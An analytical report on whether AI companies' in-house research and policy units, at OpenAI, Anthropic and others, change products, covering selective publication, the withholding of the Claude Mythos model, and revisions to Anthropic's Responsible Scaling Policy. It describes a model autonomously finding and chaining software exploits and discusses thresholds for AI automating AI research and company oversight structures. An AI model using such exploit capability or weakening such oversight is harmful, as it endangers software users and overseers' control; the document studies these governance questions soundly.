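Letting OpenAI's economists publish findings about a problem only when the company has a solution would do damage, although it is reasonable to want solutions from the company that causes the problem. A study showing that young accountants are losing work is useful to a government, a union or a student even if OpenAI has no solution. If OpenAI delayed such studies until it had one, the worst findings would take longest to appear.

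Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports that OpenAI told WIRED it had hired a chief economist and expanded the team's research to cover how people use AI, its benefits and its effects on society. Chatterji was already chief economist by October 2024, so his appointment doesn't address a complaint about events in 2025. Nor does the wider scope, because a team can study more subjects and still withhold awkward results.

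Cunningham's message and Kwon's memo together make it likely that managers put some pressure on the team, though neither identifies a particular paper that OpenAI stopped. Cunningham wrote under his own name to colleagues who knew how the team worked, and Kwon's memo reads more like a justification of a new emphasis than a denial. The four anonymous sources are weaker evidence because they may have been friends who shared one grievance, and people who leave a company often think badly of its management.

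The published work is a poorer guide than it might seem. In 2023 OpenAI published a study of which parts of the economy were vulnerable to AI, but WIRED's sources said it had since done less work of this kind, DigiconAsia reported. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), which Cunningham wrote with Chatterji and others, covers a valuable subject, but one a company can comfortably publish on. OpenAI's newsletter, *The Prompt*, carried both economic data and advocacy in 2025, with editions including "Charting AI's Productivity Boost" and "Why We Need to Build, Baby, Build".

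OpenAI continued to address the subject of jobs after the dispute. In April 2026 one of its labour economists spoke at a company event, which OpenAI released as *Understanding the Labor Market Through Real-World Usage Data* (2026). Two months later the company invited outside economists to study which workers AI was displacing. This is evidence against a ban on the subject, but OpenAI could still have been filtering work on it.

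Selective publication is hard to detect. Suppose economists at a company finish 20 studies in a year, ten with good news about AI and ten with bad, and the company publishes nine of the first group and three of the second. All 12 published papers may be accurate, and the company can cite the three with bad news as proof of its openness. Yet 75% of the published papers report good news, compared with 50% of all the studies. Outsiders have no list of OpenAI's unpublished studies that would reveal such a difference, just as they have no list of DeepMind's rejected papers.

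The reporting line makes the worry more serious. According to DigiconAsia, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who also directed OpenAI's lobbying for federal AI rules that would override state rules. Even if Lehane never changed the research, a researcher who knows that the manager two levels up has to defend the company in Washington may choose a politically safer question.

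### Advertising in ChatGPT

Zoë Hitzig, an economist and poet, resigned from OpenAI on Monday 9 February 2026, the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Hitzig had spent two years there helping to shape how it built and priced its models, and had helped to write the study of how people use ChatGPT. Explaining the resignation in The New York Times that Wednesday, Hitzig recalled once believing that a researcher could help AI developers "get ahead of the problems" their work would cause (quoted in Creative Collaboration, *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of “Facebook” path*, 2026).

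The essay was titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." Hitzig objected to what OpenAI could use advertising for. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, since models are expensive to run, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) noted. People had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, creating "an archive of human candor that has no precedent", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. Advertisers who could draw on that archive might manipulate people in ways nobody yet understood.

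OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. According to Tech Brew (2026), Hitzig doubted that the promises would last because the company was "building an economic engine" that would create pressure to break them. She thought the real question was whether companies could find arrangements "that avoid excluding people from these tools and potentially manipulating them as consumers". Tangermann noted in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that Altman had called advertising a "last resort" only two years earlier.

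Hitzig was making a forecast about incentives and didn't accuse OpenAI of having already broken its promises. Outsiders can check part of the forecast by asking ChatGPT the same questions every few months, from accounts with and without advertising, to see whether the answers begin to favour advertisers. They would find it much harder to tell how OpenAI used people's conversations to choose advertisements.

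Hitzig's job had covered pricing, so this was a product decision she might have been able to influence. OpenAI had a strong motive to proceed, as it was losing billions of dollars and most people used ChatGPT without paying. It went ahead, and Hitzig, who later took a post at the Anthropic Institute, concluded that the company was no longer asking the questions that had attracted economists like her. She may have helped shape the promises about labelling before she left, but neither she nor OpenAI has said so.

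### The programmes of 2026

Much of OpenAI's new policy work in 2026 consisted of proposals and grants. In April its global affairs department, which Lehane ran, published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of ideas for sharing the wealth from AI and making institutions more resilient. OpenAI also promised grants to people who wanted to develop or challenge these ideas, and planned to open the OpenAI Workshop, a place for policy discussions, in Washington in May.

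More than 400 people and organisations responded. OpenAI announced 14 winners on 17 August in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). They share $1 million, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to another $1 million in credit for OpenAI's models. Chalfant (2026) noted in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that the American recipients came from across the political spectrum.

Some of the projects could produce results that OpenAI would dislike. The Institute for Security and Technology plans to define warning signs that an AI system is improving itself out of control, and to specify when companies and governments should respond. The Tax Foundation will study how to raise revenue if AI shifts income from workers to companies. The Abundance Institute's project is closer to OpenAI's commercial interests, as it will examine how American states can generate more electricity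 for data centres.

These sums are too small to make an organization like the Tax Foundation depend on OpenAI. The company's influence comes from choosing the winners and setting the topic. A think tank that wanted to study whether OpenAI should release its models more slowly would have had little reason to answer a call for ideas about industrial policy. The projects run for six months and their results are due in 2027, so they can't yet have changed anything.

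The economists have a separate programme, the Economic Research Exchange, which OpenAI launched on 8 June 2026 to produce "credible, independent evidence" about AI's effects on workers and companies (OpenAI, 2026). Under terms published the same day, each selected project gets $25,000 and a further $7,500 a month for a research assistant (OpenAI, 2026). The more valuable reward is access to data on how people use OpenAI's products, which economists can't get anywhere else. Researchers must sign a confidentiality agreement and don't see people's conversations.

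The suggested questions are good, and several are awkward for OpenAI. They include which workers AI displaces, who fails to benefit, and whether AI makes markets more concentrated. Researchers control how they design and analyse their studies, but they must share interim findings with OpenAI's economists and publish through an "agreed OpenAI review path", which is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

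A privacy check is necessary with data like this. "Appropriate context" is a much looser test, and a company could use it to ask for a more positive introduction or to delay an unwelcome paper until it would draw less attention. OpenAI offered Brundage's venture better terms in 2024, when it promised no review. OpenAI could make the Exchange more credible by reviewing papers only for privacy and factual errors, and by setting a deadline after which the researcher could publish anyway.

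OpenAI's policy research and political work overlap most clearly in their leadership. If the reporting lines of late 2025 still applied in summer 2026, Lehane had authority over the lobbying, the policy proposals, the grants and the economists. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has personally contributed election money to Leading the Future, a political fund that favours national AI rules over a patchwork of state laws. Those donations are separate from OpenAI's research grants, and no evidence links them to a particular study. In-house economists would still be useful to a lobbyist who wants to argue that AI will spread prosperity, especially if papers with more pessimistic findings stay unpublished.

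### Findings and products

There is no public record of an economic finding that led OpenAI to delay, restrict or withdraw a product. The study of how people use ChatGPT may have informed product plans, and Hitzig worked on pricing, but OpenAI hasn't named a decision that followed from either. The 2026 policy proposals mostly concern what governments should do about AI, so all of them could be adopted without any change to ChatGPT.

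The policy researchers have a better record of influencing safety practice than the economists, though most of it is old. People who read GPT-2's output, tested the model or imitated it all affected when OpenAI released the next version, and the company documented how. To match that, the economists would need, for example, to publish a study of ChatGPT's effect on junior staff, and OpenAI would need to change how it sells ChatGPT to employers and state that the study was the reason.

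## The Anthropic Institute: a think tank that includes a model-testing team

In March 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, put its economists and social scientists in the same unit as a red team and called it the Anthropic Institute. Four weeks later, the company withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The red team's work very probably contributed to that decision. There is much less evidence that the rest of the institute has changed a product.

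### Who works there and how independent they are

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads the Institute, which opened on 11 March 2026. He had been OpenAI's policy director when it released GPT-2 in stages. The Institute started with about 30 staff from three existing teams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. The Frontier Red Team looks for the limits of what a model can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research tracks AI's effects on jobs and the economy. In one project that SiliconANGLE (2026) described, the red team had Claude search the Firefox browser's code for vulnerabilities, then tested whether it could work out how to exploit them.

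In its launch statement, Anthropic promised that the Institute would report "candidly" on what the company learns from building its models. It also announced work on forecasting AI progress and on how AI will affect the legal system. The first hires included Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind, and Zoë Hitzig, who had left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT.

A separate Public Policy team under Sarah Heck handles lobbying and works on subjects such as export controls, transparency rules and electricity prices. This is a better arrangement than OpenAI's in late 2025, when the chief economist reported to the executive who directed the company's lobbying. An Institute economist who finds that Claude is putting people out of work doesn't have to report this to the person in charge of lobbying Congress.

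The launch statement has no rules to protect the researchers, though. It doesn't specify who approves their papers, who sets their budget or whether a manager can end a project. The Decoder reported that Clark told The Verge he had "no concerns" about research funding, but a founder's confidence doesn't guarantee his staff that funding if the company needs to save money.

Clark also has a large stake in the company. Under the share sale described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders, including Clark, will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Clark can therefore get a hearing for the Institute's findings more easily than Miles Brundage could as an adviser at OpenAI. But he is also one of the people with the most to lose if a finding damages Anthropic.

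Anthropic counts outside reviewers of its catastrophic risk reports as independent only if neither they nor anyone above them in their organisation has a financial interest in the company. The Institute would fail that test because it is part of Anthropic. Anton Korinek, who leads a study there of how AI could transform the economy, may have more freedom than the other staff because he is on leave from a professorship at the University of Virginia and has that job to return to.

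### What the red team found in Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers didn't know about (zero-days), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

For example, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In FFmpeg, a widely used video program, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, so that someone with an ordinary user account could take complete control of the machine. Anthropic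 said the model had found nearly all of the vulnerabilities without human steering.

The developers of all three programs had released fixes by the time of the announcement, and the red team published technical details on its blog. For many of the other flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that is computed from a document but reveals nothing about its contents. When the red team later releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had written it by April. This approach helps Anthropic prove that a model is dangerous without giving everyone the means to cause harm, a problem OpenAI never solved with GPT-2. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* made the same comparison and noted that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had concrete findings to support its decision.

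### Who decided, and who got access

Anthropic hasn't credited the decision to the Institute or to any named person. In the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that the "large increase in capabilities has led us to decide" against general release. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally have the final say on releases that raise catastrophic risks, so they probably approved this decision. The red team can't block a release under the company's rules, but it could supply the evidence, which was alarming in this case.

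No rule required the company to act on it. Anthropic's main safety rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had rewritten six weeks earlier with no mention of cyberattacks. A comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* quotes the system card as stating that the decision did not stem from the policy's requirements. A critic could conclude that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release and that managers had to improvise. The commenter preferred a milder reading, that the policy focuses on the most extreme risks and wasn't written to address the specific threat Mythos posed. Under either reading, the public has to rely on the managers' judgement.

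Anthropic first gave access to Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

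The company widened access by separating the model's general abilities from its dangerous ones. In June it released one new model in two forms. According to their Anthropic system card, Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a few trusted partners. On 6 October the company opened an expanded programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. A month later it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*.

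### Safety, scarce computing or marketing?

Sceptics suspected that Anthropic withheld Mythos because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone who would want it. OpenAI told investors the same thing, according to Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*. But OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for customers, so it had a reason to describe its rival as short of hardware.

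Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported customer complaints that Claude had got worse, including one from a senior director at the chipmaker AMD. Some users speculated that Anthropic had scaled Claude back to free capacity for Mythos. The company replied that it had adjusted how much reasoning Claude does by default, which also affects how much computing each answer needs.

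The Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee wrote in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (2026) that the accusation had grown louder by May. Anthropic's service had been unreliable, and outside analysis suggested that Mythos might be a less fearsome advance than the company had implied. Anthropic maintained that it had restricted the model purely for safety.

A company that is only short of computing power can raise its price or start a waiting list, and has no reason to care what customers do with the model. Anthropic chose organisations that maintain important software, which fits the safety explanation better. Stronger evidence came in June, when it released a model of this class to the public but kept the cybersecurity safeguards on, since blocking hackers' requests does almost nothing to relieve a shortage of chips.

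Anthropic may still have had mixed motives in April. If it couldn't have served the public until summer anyway, it gave up little by withholding the model, and the decision is weaker evidence of how it would treat a model it was ready to sell. Records of how much capacity it had reserved for a general launch would help settle this.

Marketing is harder to rule out. A model too dangerous to sell is good advertising for the company that made it, and the partners were the kind of customers Anthropic wanted. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. Once the free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. At the output price, $100 million in credits would buy 800 billion tokens, which made the credits a generous free trial as well as a large gift to defenders. But the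 flaws the model found were real, as the developers who fixed them could see, and advertising wouldn't have required that.

The Mythos decision does fairly well on the five questions used for the other companies. It matched the red team's findings, it delayed general sales, and published fixes support the technical claims. It does worse on the first question because, before testing Mythos, Anthropic had no public rule about what it would do with a model that could hack this well. The decision may also have had reasons other than safety research, including the company's talks with American officials about the model's offensive abilities.

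The Institute deserves less credit than its red team, which predates it. The Institute was only 27 days old when Anthropic announced the decision, and the same people would almost certainly have found the same flaws without the merger. The merger might matter later if the economists help work out who would suffer most from an attack, or if Clark's position makes the next warning harder to ignore.

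Anthropic may have had some influence on its competitors. When Google restricted its Gemini 4 Argon model in September 2026, it followed the same approach as Anthropic and gave access first to people who defend computer systems. Google knew this approach well from being a partner in Project Glasswing, but a company with a similar model and similar fears could easily have thought of it on its own.

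### The models the government took away

The American government caused a second withdrawal that year when it ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend its two most powerful models. Lawfare later reported that they returned on 1 July. The order is not evidence that the Institute or anyone else at Anthropic influenced a product.

The newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* distinguishes the June order from a pause governed by safety rules, which people might confuse because both make models unavailable. The essay defines a governed pause as one that applies to building the next model, starts before a release or some other fixed point, and follows a rule the company accepted in advance. The June order met none of these conditions. Anthropic's April decision met only the second, since it came before release but followed no existing rule and didn't stop the company from training the next model.

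The order also makes it harder to tell whether the red team influenced any of Anthropic's later actions. When the company set up its three levels of access in October, it knew the government could remove a model from the market. Its careful vetting of security professionals may therefore reflect a wish to avoid another order as much as the red team's advice.

### Does research on users change Claude?

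At the launch, Anthropic said what the Institute learns would inform "how our company as a whole chooses to act". The red team's research plausibly influenced a product. Its tests showed that Mythos Preview could exploit software, Anthropic said it needed better ways to block the most dangerous outputs, and Fable 5 reached the public with safeguards against such uses.

Nothing comparable is documented for the Societal Impacts team. The launch statement gives no example of the team's findings changing Claude's training. The Responsible Scaling Policy mentions societal impacts research only as addressing concerns outside the policy, so the team's results cannot trigger a safeguard or delay a model under it. Anthropic hired Hitzig to "connect our economics work to model training and development", which suggests that the connection was still weak or missing in March.

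Convincing evidence that the institute affects safety practice would connect a research finding to a change in Claude. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a survey of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, many of whom said they wanted AI to give them more time for life outside work. Suppose the researchers then found that Claude often prolongs conversations after it has answered the question. Engineers could train the next version to stop sooner, and the system card could cite the finding and report the average conversation length before and after. The evidence would be even stronger if people then used Claude less and Anthropic earned less from it.

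Without a record like that, a finding and a later improvement may be unrelated. Engineers may, for example, have noticed the same fault in customer complaints. Societal Impacts may also have changed Claude many times through conversations that nobody wrote up. If so, Anthropic is missing an easy way to show its researchers' influence.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company had to have matching safeguards in place, and it would pause if it couldn't build them in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares the old and new rules in detail.

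| Subject | Before February 2026 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Delays promised only in certain competitive situations |
| Protecting models from theft by powerful states | Required at higher levels of ability | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic had to argue that it had made the risks acceptable | Anthropic promises to pursue its own safety goals; the argument is a recommendation for the industry |
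| Cyberattacks | Under active assessment | Not mentioned |
| Public reporting | Reports on particular models and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals |

Anthropic (2026) said parts of its old approach had proved unworkable. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold for biological weapons, governments had moved slowly, and no company could meet the highest security standards alone. It also argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

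Anthropic's new promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing. It will delay a "highly capable" model as needed if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Neither promise applies in an even race with one reckless competitor, a situation that worries many people, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and the reckless company couldn't make a strong argument that it had contained the risk. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

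Anthropic would have to explain a decision to go ahead. If the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous plays a major part in that decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and are independent of its managers, according to Anthropic (2026), which announced in July that the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke had joined them. This requirement gives people with no financial stake in the company the power to refuse approval, which none of the advisory bodies at Google or OpenAI clearly had.

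The old promise was also weaker than many people believed, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself. Williams and Freund criticised Anthropic for failing to correct that impression. They disliked the new version at first but came to think that an honest, weaker promise was better than a strong one the company wouldn't keep. They still worried that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other companies might copy the weaker promise without the new reports.

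Their argument is persuasive on honesty. Anthropic changed the rule openly and before breaking it, so this wasn't policy–practice decoupling. But a company that revises a promise when keeping it starts to look burdensome gives outsiders less reason to trust its next one. The old policy did lead to some safety work, which is the most useful evidence in its favor. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons in order to comply with the policy, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but the rule was specific and public, and the safeguards came after it.

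Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. It sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company considers this threshold crossed if AI doubles the pace of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If models normally become 9 times better in a year by some measure, they would have to become about 81 times better (9 × 9). Google's framework has a similar threshold but gives no number for it.

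The July version also addressed the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress without AI's help would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year, and AI tools bring it back up to 9. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the overall pace is the same as before. It argues that such a trend may simply continue. A critic could reply that AI would then be doing much of the research, which is what the threshold was supposed to detect. The definition matters because outside review is compulsory only if a model is above this threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report. Since April, the Trust has also been able to ask for a review at any time.

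Version 3.0 came out 15 days before the Institute opened, so it can't be attributed to the Institute. Version 3.4 does not give the Institute a role by name. "Internal subject matter experts" draft the risk reports, and they may well include members of the red team.

### The leaked bill and the share sale

Anthropic's defence of the new policy relies heavily on government action. If no company can safely stop alone, the obvious answer is a law that binds them all, and Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's lobbying did not go as far as this argument implies. In October 2026, Politico published a leaked confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress.

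Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The reply addresses the state laws better than the court test. Anthropic says in its own policy that evidence about dangerous abilities is often ambiguous, and a government that had to prove imminent catastrophe in court would find such evidence very hard to use.

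The Public Policy team handles legislation, so we can probably infer little about the Institute's researchers from the bill. But it does show the limits of separating the two teams, since the Institute can publish candid papers about the risks of AI while the Public Policy team proposes a law that makes those risks difficult to act on.

Commercial pressure was also growing. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that experts think this gives the company wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said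 the real test would come when the public benefit became costly, and wondered whether competition from less restricted Chinese models would make American companies reconsider their safeguards.

Anthropic's answer is an ownership structure in which the Trust will elect most of the directors and the founders will control just over half the votes on other matters, so ordinary shareholders couldn't easily force the company to release a model like Mythos. But this leaves the decision to the founders and trustees, whether or not their judgement is good. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which makes greed a less likely motive, but they may still want Anthropic to win for other reasons.

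### The Public Benefit Report and the Fund

The 2026 Public Benefit Report is Anthropic's first annual assessment of whether it is keeping to its purpose. In the foreword, its president, Daniela Amodei, wrote that the company didn't expect anyone to take its progress on faith and would explain "how we define success". Anthropic therefore both chose the measures and graded itself against them. The company's own assessment takes up roughly a dozen pages, followed by about two pages of closing commentary from the Trust.

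The five goals on the web page for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* describe outcomes for the world rather than for the company: AI safety is technically solved, safe practice is universal and backed by law, AI strengthens democracy, AI expands prosperity, and everyone shares the benefits. Some of these could happen even if Anthropic did nothing, and its hard work might not bring about any of them.

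The third goal includes democracies holding the lead in AI. The Public Policy team lobbies for this and for export controls, so a lobbying success in Washington can also appear in the report as a benefit to humanity. Many people would agree that it is one, but an independent body might also have chosen to measure whether export controls harm users in poorer countries, or whether racing China makes everyone less careful.

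Outsiders can check some of the examples. Amodei wrote that people defending computer systems had used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. Developers can confirm the flaws in their own programs, and the public can see many of the fixes. The number of flaws fixed would be a better measure of safety than the number found, because attackers can still exploit an unfixed flaw. Anthropic seems to recognise this, since its *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes shifting support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing and fixing them.

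Anthropic says that in Burkina Faso, dashboards built with Claude showed that health workers had attended only 1,762 births, although over 6,000 women had visited clinics for prenatal care. The International Rescue Committee is investigating the discrepancy and could say whether the finding led to better care. The work is valuable, but it is evidence that Claude is useful, which few people doubt. To judge whether the company puts the public first, readers would need examples of it giving something up, such as a list of products it delayed and what it lost by delaying them.

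Claims about how Claude affects its users are the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic holds the conversation data. Outside researchers could test these claims if they had access to data on how people use Claude. They would need to choose their own questions and publish without Anthropic's approval. Otherwise, the company could favour good news in the way OpenAI's former economists described.

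On 18 October, eight days before it filed the prospectus, Anthropic also announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. If shareholders approve, the Fund will receive 5% of the company's shares, and the board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026).

If the baseline were $100 billion, the Fund would start with shares worth $5 billion. If the company's value then rose to $150 billion, those shares would be worth $7.5 billion, and the board could raise the stake to 7%, or $10.5 billion. New shareholders might well prefer that the board not add the extra $3 billion.

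Even the first 5% is a substantial sacrifice, and far more than the grants OpenAI offered to think tanks. Anthropic says it won't use the Fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. But it wholly owns the Fund, and chose that form over a conventional charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. It might make large donations to non-profits or pay particular groups of people, perhaps including workers who lose their jobs to AI. If some of the money went to researchers who study Claude, they would depend on Anthropic for funding, and the company's rules for outside reviewers would disqualify some of them from reviewing its risk reports.

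## How the cases compare, and what studies of many companies find

In the best-documented cases, the staff who affected a product had test results to show but no formal power to stop a release. The table shows the record for each company, with "Unknown" marking points that have no clear public answer.

| Body | Reporting line | Blocking power | Who approves publication | Best documented effect on a product | Strongest contrary evidence |
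|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Research Institute | A senior vice president who has also overseen legal affairs and public relations | None known | Unknown | Probably supplied the name, and perhaps the wide scope, of a national rule on AI-generated media | The state imposed the restrictions; the institute had urged it not to rush |
| AliResearch (Alibaba) | Unknown | None known | Unknown | None | Other Alibaba units do the technical safety work |
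| SenseTime's institute and ethics committee | A vice president chairs the committee | Can reject, halt or withdraw a product, on paper | Unknown | None named | No published count of refusals |
| Megvii's institute and ethics committee | The committee advises the board | Unclear | Unknown | None | Megvii would not explain its "Uyghur alert" |
| Naver Future AI Center | Chief executive | None; the board decides | Unknown | None named | Naver dropped its strictest rules in 2026 |
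| Microsoft Office of Responsible AI | A council under the president and the chief technology officer oversees the programme | Can forbid "restricted" uses; otherwise negotiates | Unknown | Azure Face lost its emotion estimates | A Bing test in India went ahead without a required review |
| Google and DeepMind research units | Research managers | An unnamed "governance function" must agree to a release | Company reviewers, with stricter rules at DeepMind by 2025 | Tests for dangerous abilities before major releases | A manager told researchers to withdraw a critical paper in 2020 |
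| OpenAI policy and economic teams | In late 2025 the chief economist reported to the executive in charge of lobbying | None | OpenAI, under internal rules | Staged release of GPT-2 | No public record of an economic finding changing a product |
| Anthropic Institute | A co-founder leads it | None; executives decide | Unknown | Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview | The red team predates the institute, and no rule required the decision |

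### Vetoes, test results and a place in the process

SenseTime's committee has the most explicit blocking power in the table, but the company has never named a product that the committee stopped. The policy staff who wanted to hold back GPT-2 had no veto, and neither did the red team that tested Mythos.

A veto matters when managers and reviewers disagree. Executives seem to have agreed with their researchers about GPT-2 and Mythos, so those decisions don't show that vetoes are useless, and they are poor evidence of what happens to a finding that executives don't want to hear. Where there is a record of disagreement, the reviewers mostly lost. Microsoft launched its image generator without blocking the names of living artists, and Google released Bard over the objections of two reviewers. The main counterexample is the police camera work that Microsoft says it refused, for which the company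 is the only source.

A formal power to object can also be weaker than it looks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's ranking of AI developers, recommends that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The index also finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

Control of test results is more consistently associated with influence. OpenAI had readers' ratings of GPT-2's text, Anthropic had test results showing thousands of software flaws, and DeepMind's researchers had worked out how to test for dangerous abilities before the company required it. Tencent's researchers also had test results, from their study of left-behind children, but there is no sign that the company's Hunyuan model changed as a result. This is probably because the other companies' results reached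 people who were about to decide whether to release a model, whereas nobody at Tencent had to act on a low score.

Having a place in the release process therefore seems to matter too. Microsoft's Standard applied to every product team, including the one behind Azure Face. A written rule can also outlast the people who promote it, as Microsoft's did when the company closed its Ethics and Society team. But a team in a hurry may skip a review, as Microsoft did in India. These conclusions are tentative because they rest on only four or five good examples among nine companies.

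### China, South Korea and the United States

The Chinese institutes most clearly influence the state. An institute that helps draft a rule may affect its parent company's products more than it could by writing to the company's engineers. The state's early warnings also make it hard to attribute a company's restraint to its own staff.

In South Korea, Naver's center may have had its greatest influence by employing Ha Jung-woo, who left to advise the president. Naver's new safety framework uses definitions from the country's AI law, but the law's fines are too small to have put much pressure on the company.

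American companies faced fewer binding rules on AI for most of the period, and the pressure on them came largely from journalists, employees and courts. This difference affected both how the companies behaved and how much evidence of their behavior became public. A recording of a Microsoft meeting, an OpenAI economist's farewell message and Google's internal emails all became public, while the nearest Chinese equivalent is a test report that Huawei left on its website by accident. "None" in a Chinese company's row is therefore weaker evidence of failure than in an American company's.

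Academic research does little to fill this gap. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, only nine of which included participants from Asia. Several studies found that technically trained Asian staff were enthusiastic about progress and played down responsible AI. In one comparison, American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners hoped it would narrow income gaps between regions. Deng and colleagues treat the Chinese answers as a sign of low awareness, which seems a little unfair, since regional poverty is also an ethical concern.

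### What the staff say

The people in these studies mostly work closer to products than policy institute staff do. If they struggle to change a launch, an institute that only publishes papers will probably find it even harder.

In 2019 Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd published an ethnographic study of "ethics owners" in Silicon Valley, the employees whose job is to examine the social consequences of their company's technology. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) summarises three beliefs the study identified that hinder this work. The first is meritocracy, which leads experts in one field to claim authority in others, so engineers may feel qualified to judge harms to people very unlike themselves. The second is technological solutionism, the belief that every problem has a technical fix, so ethics owners have to keep explaining why some don't. The third is market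 fundamentalism, the belief that a safeguard is acceptable only as far as the market allows, which makes it hard to argue for anything that would slow a product down, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021).

Metcalf, Moss and boyd also found that displaying seriousness about ethics became "a more important sign of ethical practices than real changes to a product", in a passage quoted in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*. Ethics owners tried to respond to outside criticism, but could do so only in ways their companies would accept. The researchers didn't conclude that ethics owners were insincere.

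Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed practitioners at major companies that develop or use AI. They asked which organisational structures helped or hindered responsible AI work, and which ones practitioners would like to have. This distinction also matters when reading corporate documents, because a flowchart of an ethics review may show a process the company already uses or one it would like to have.

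*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of the daily work. The researchers contacted more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting companies with about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees. They also spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. One of the four researchers worked at Google.

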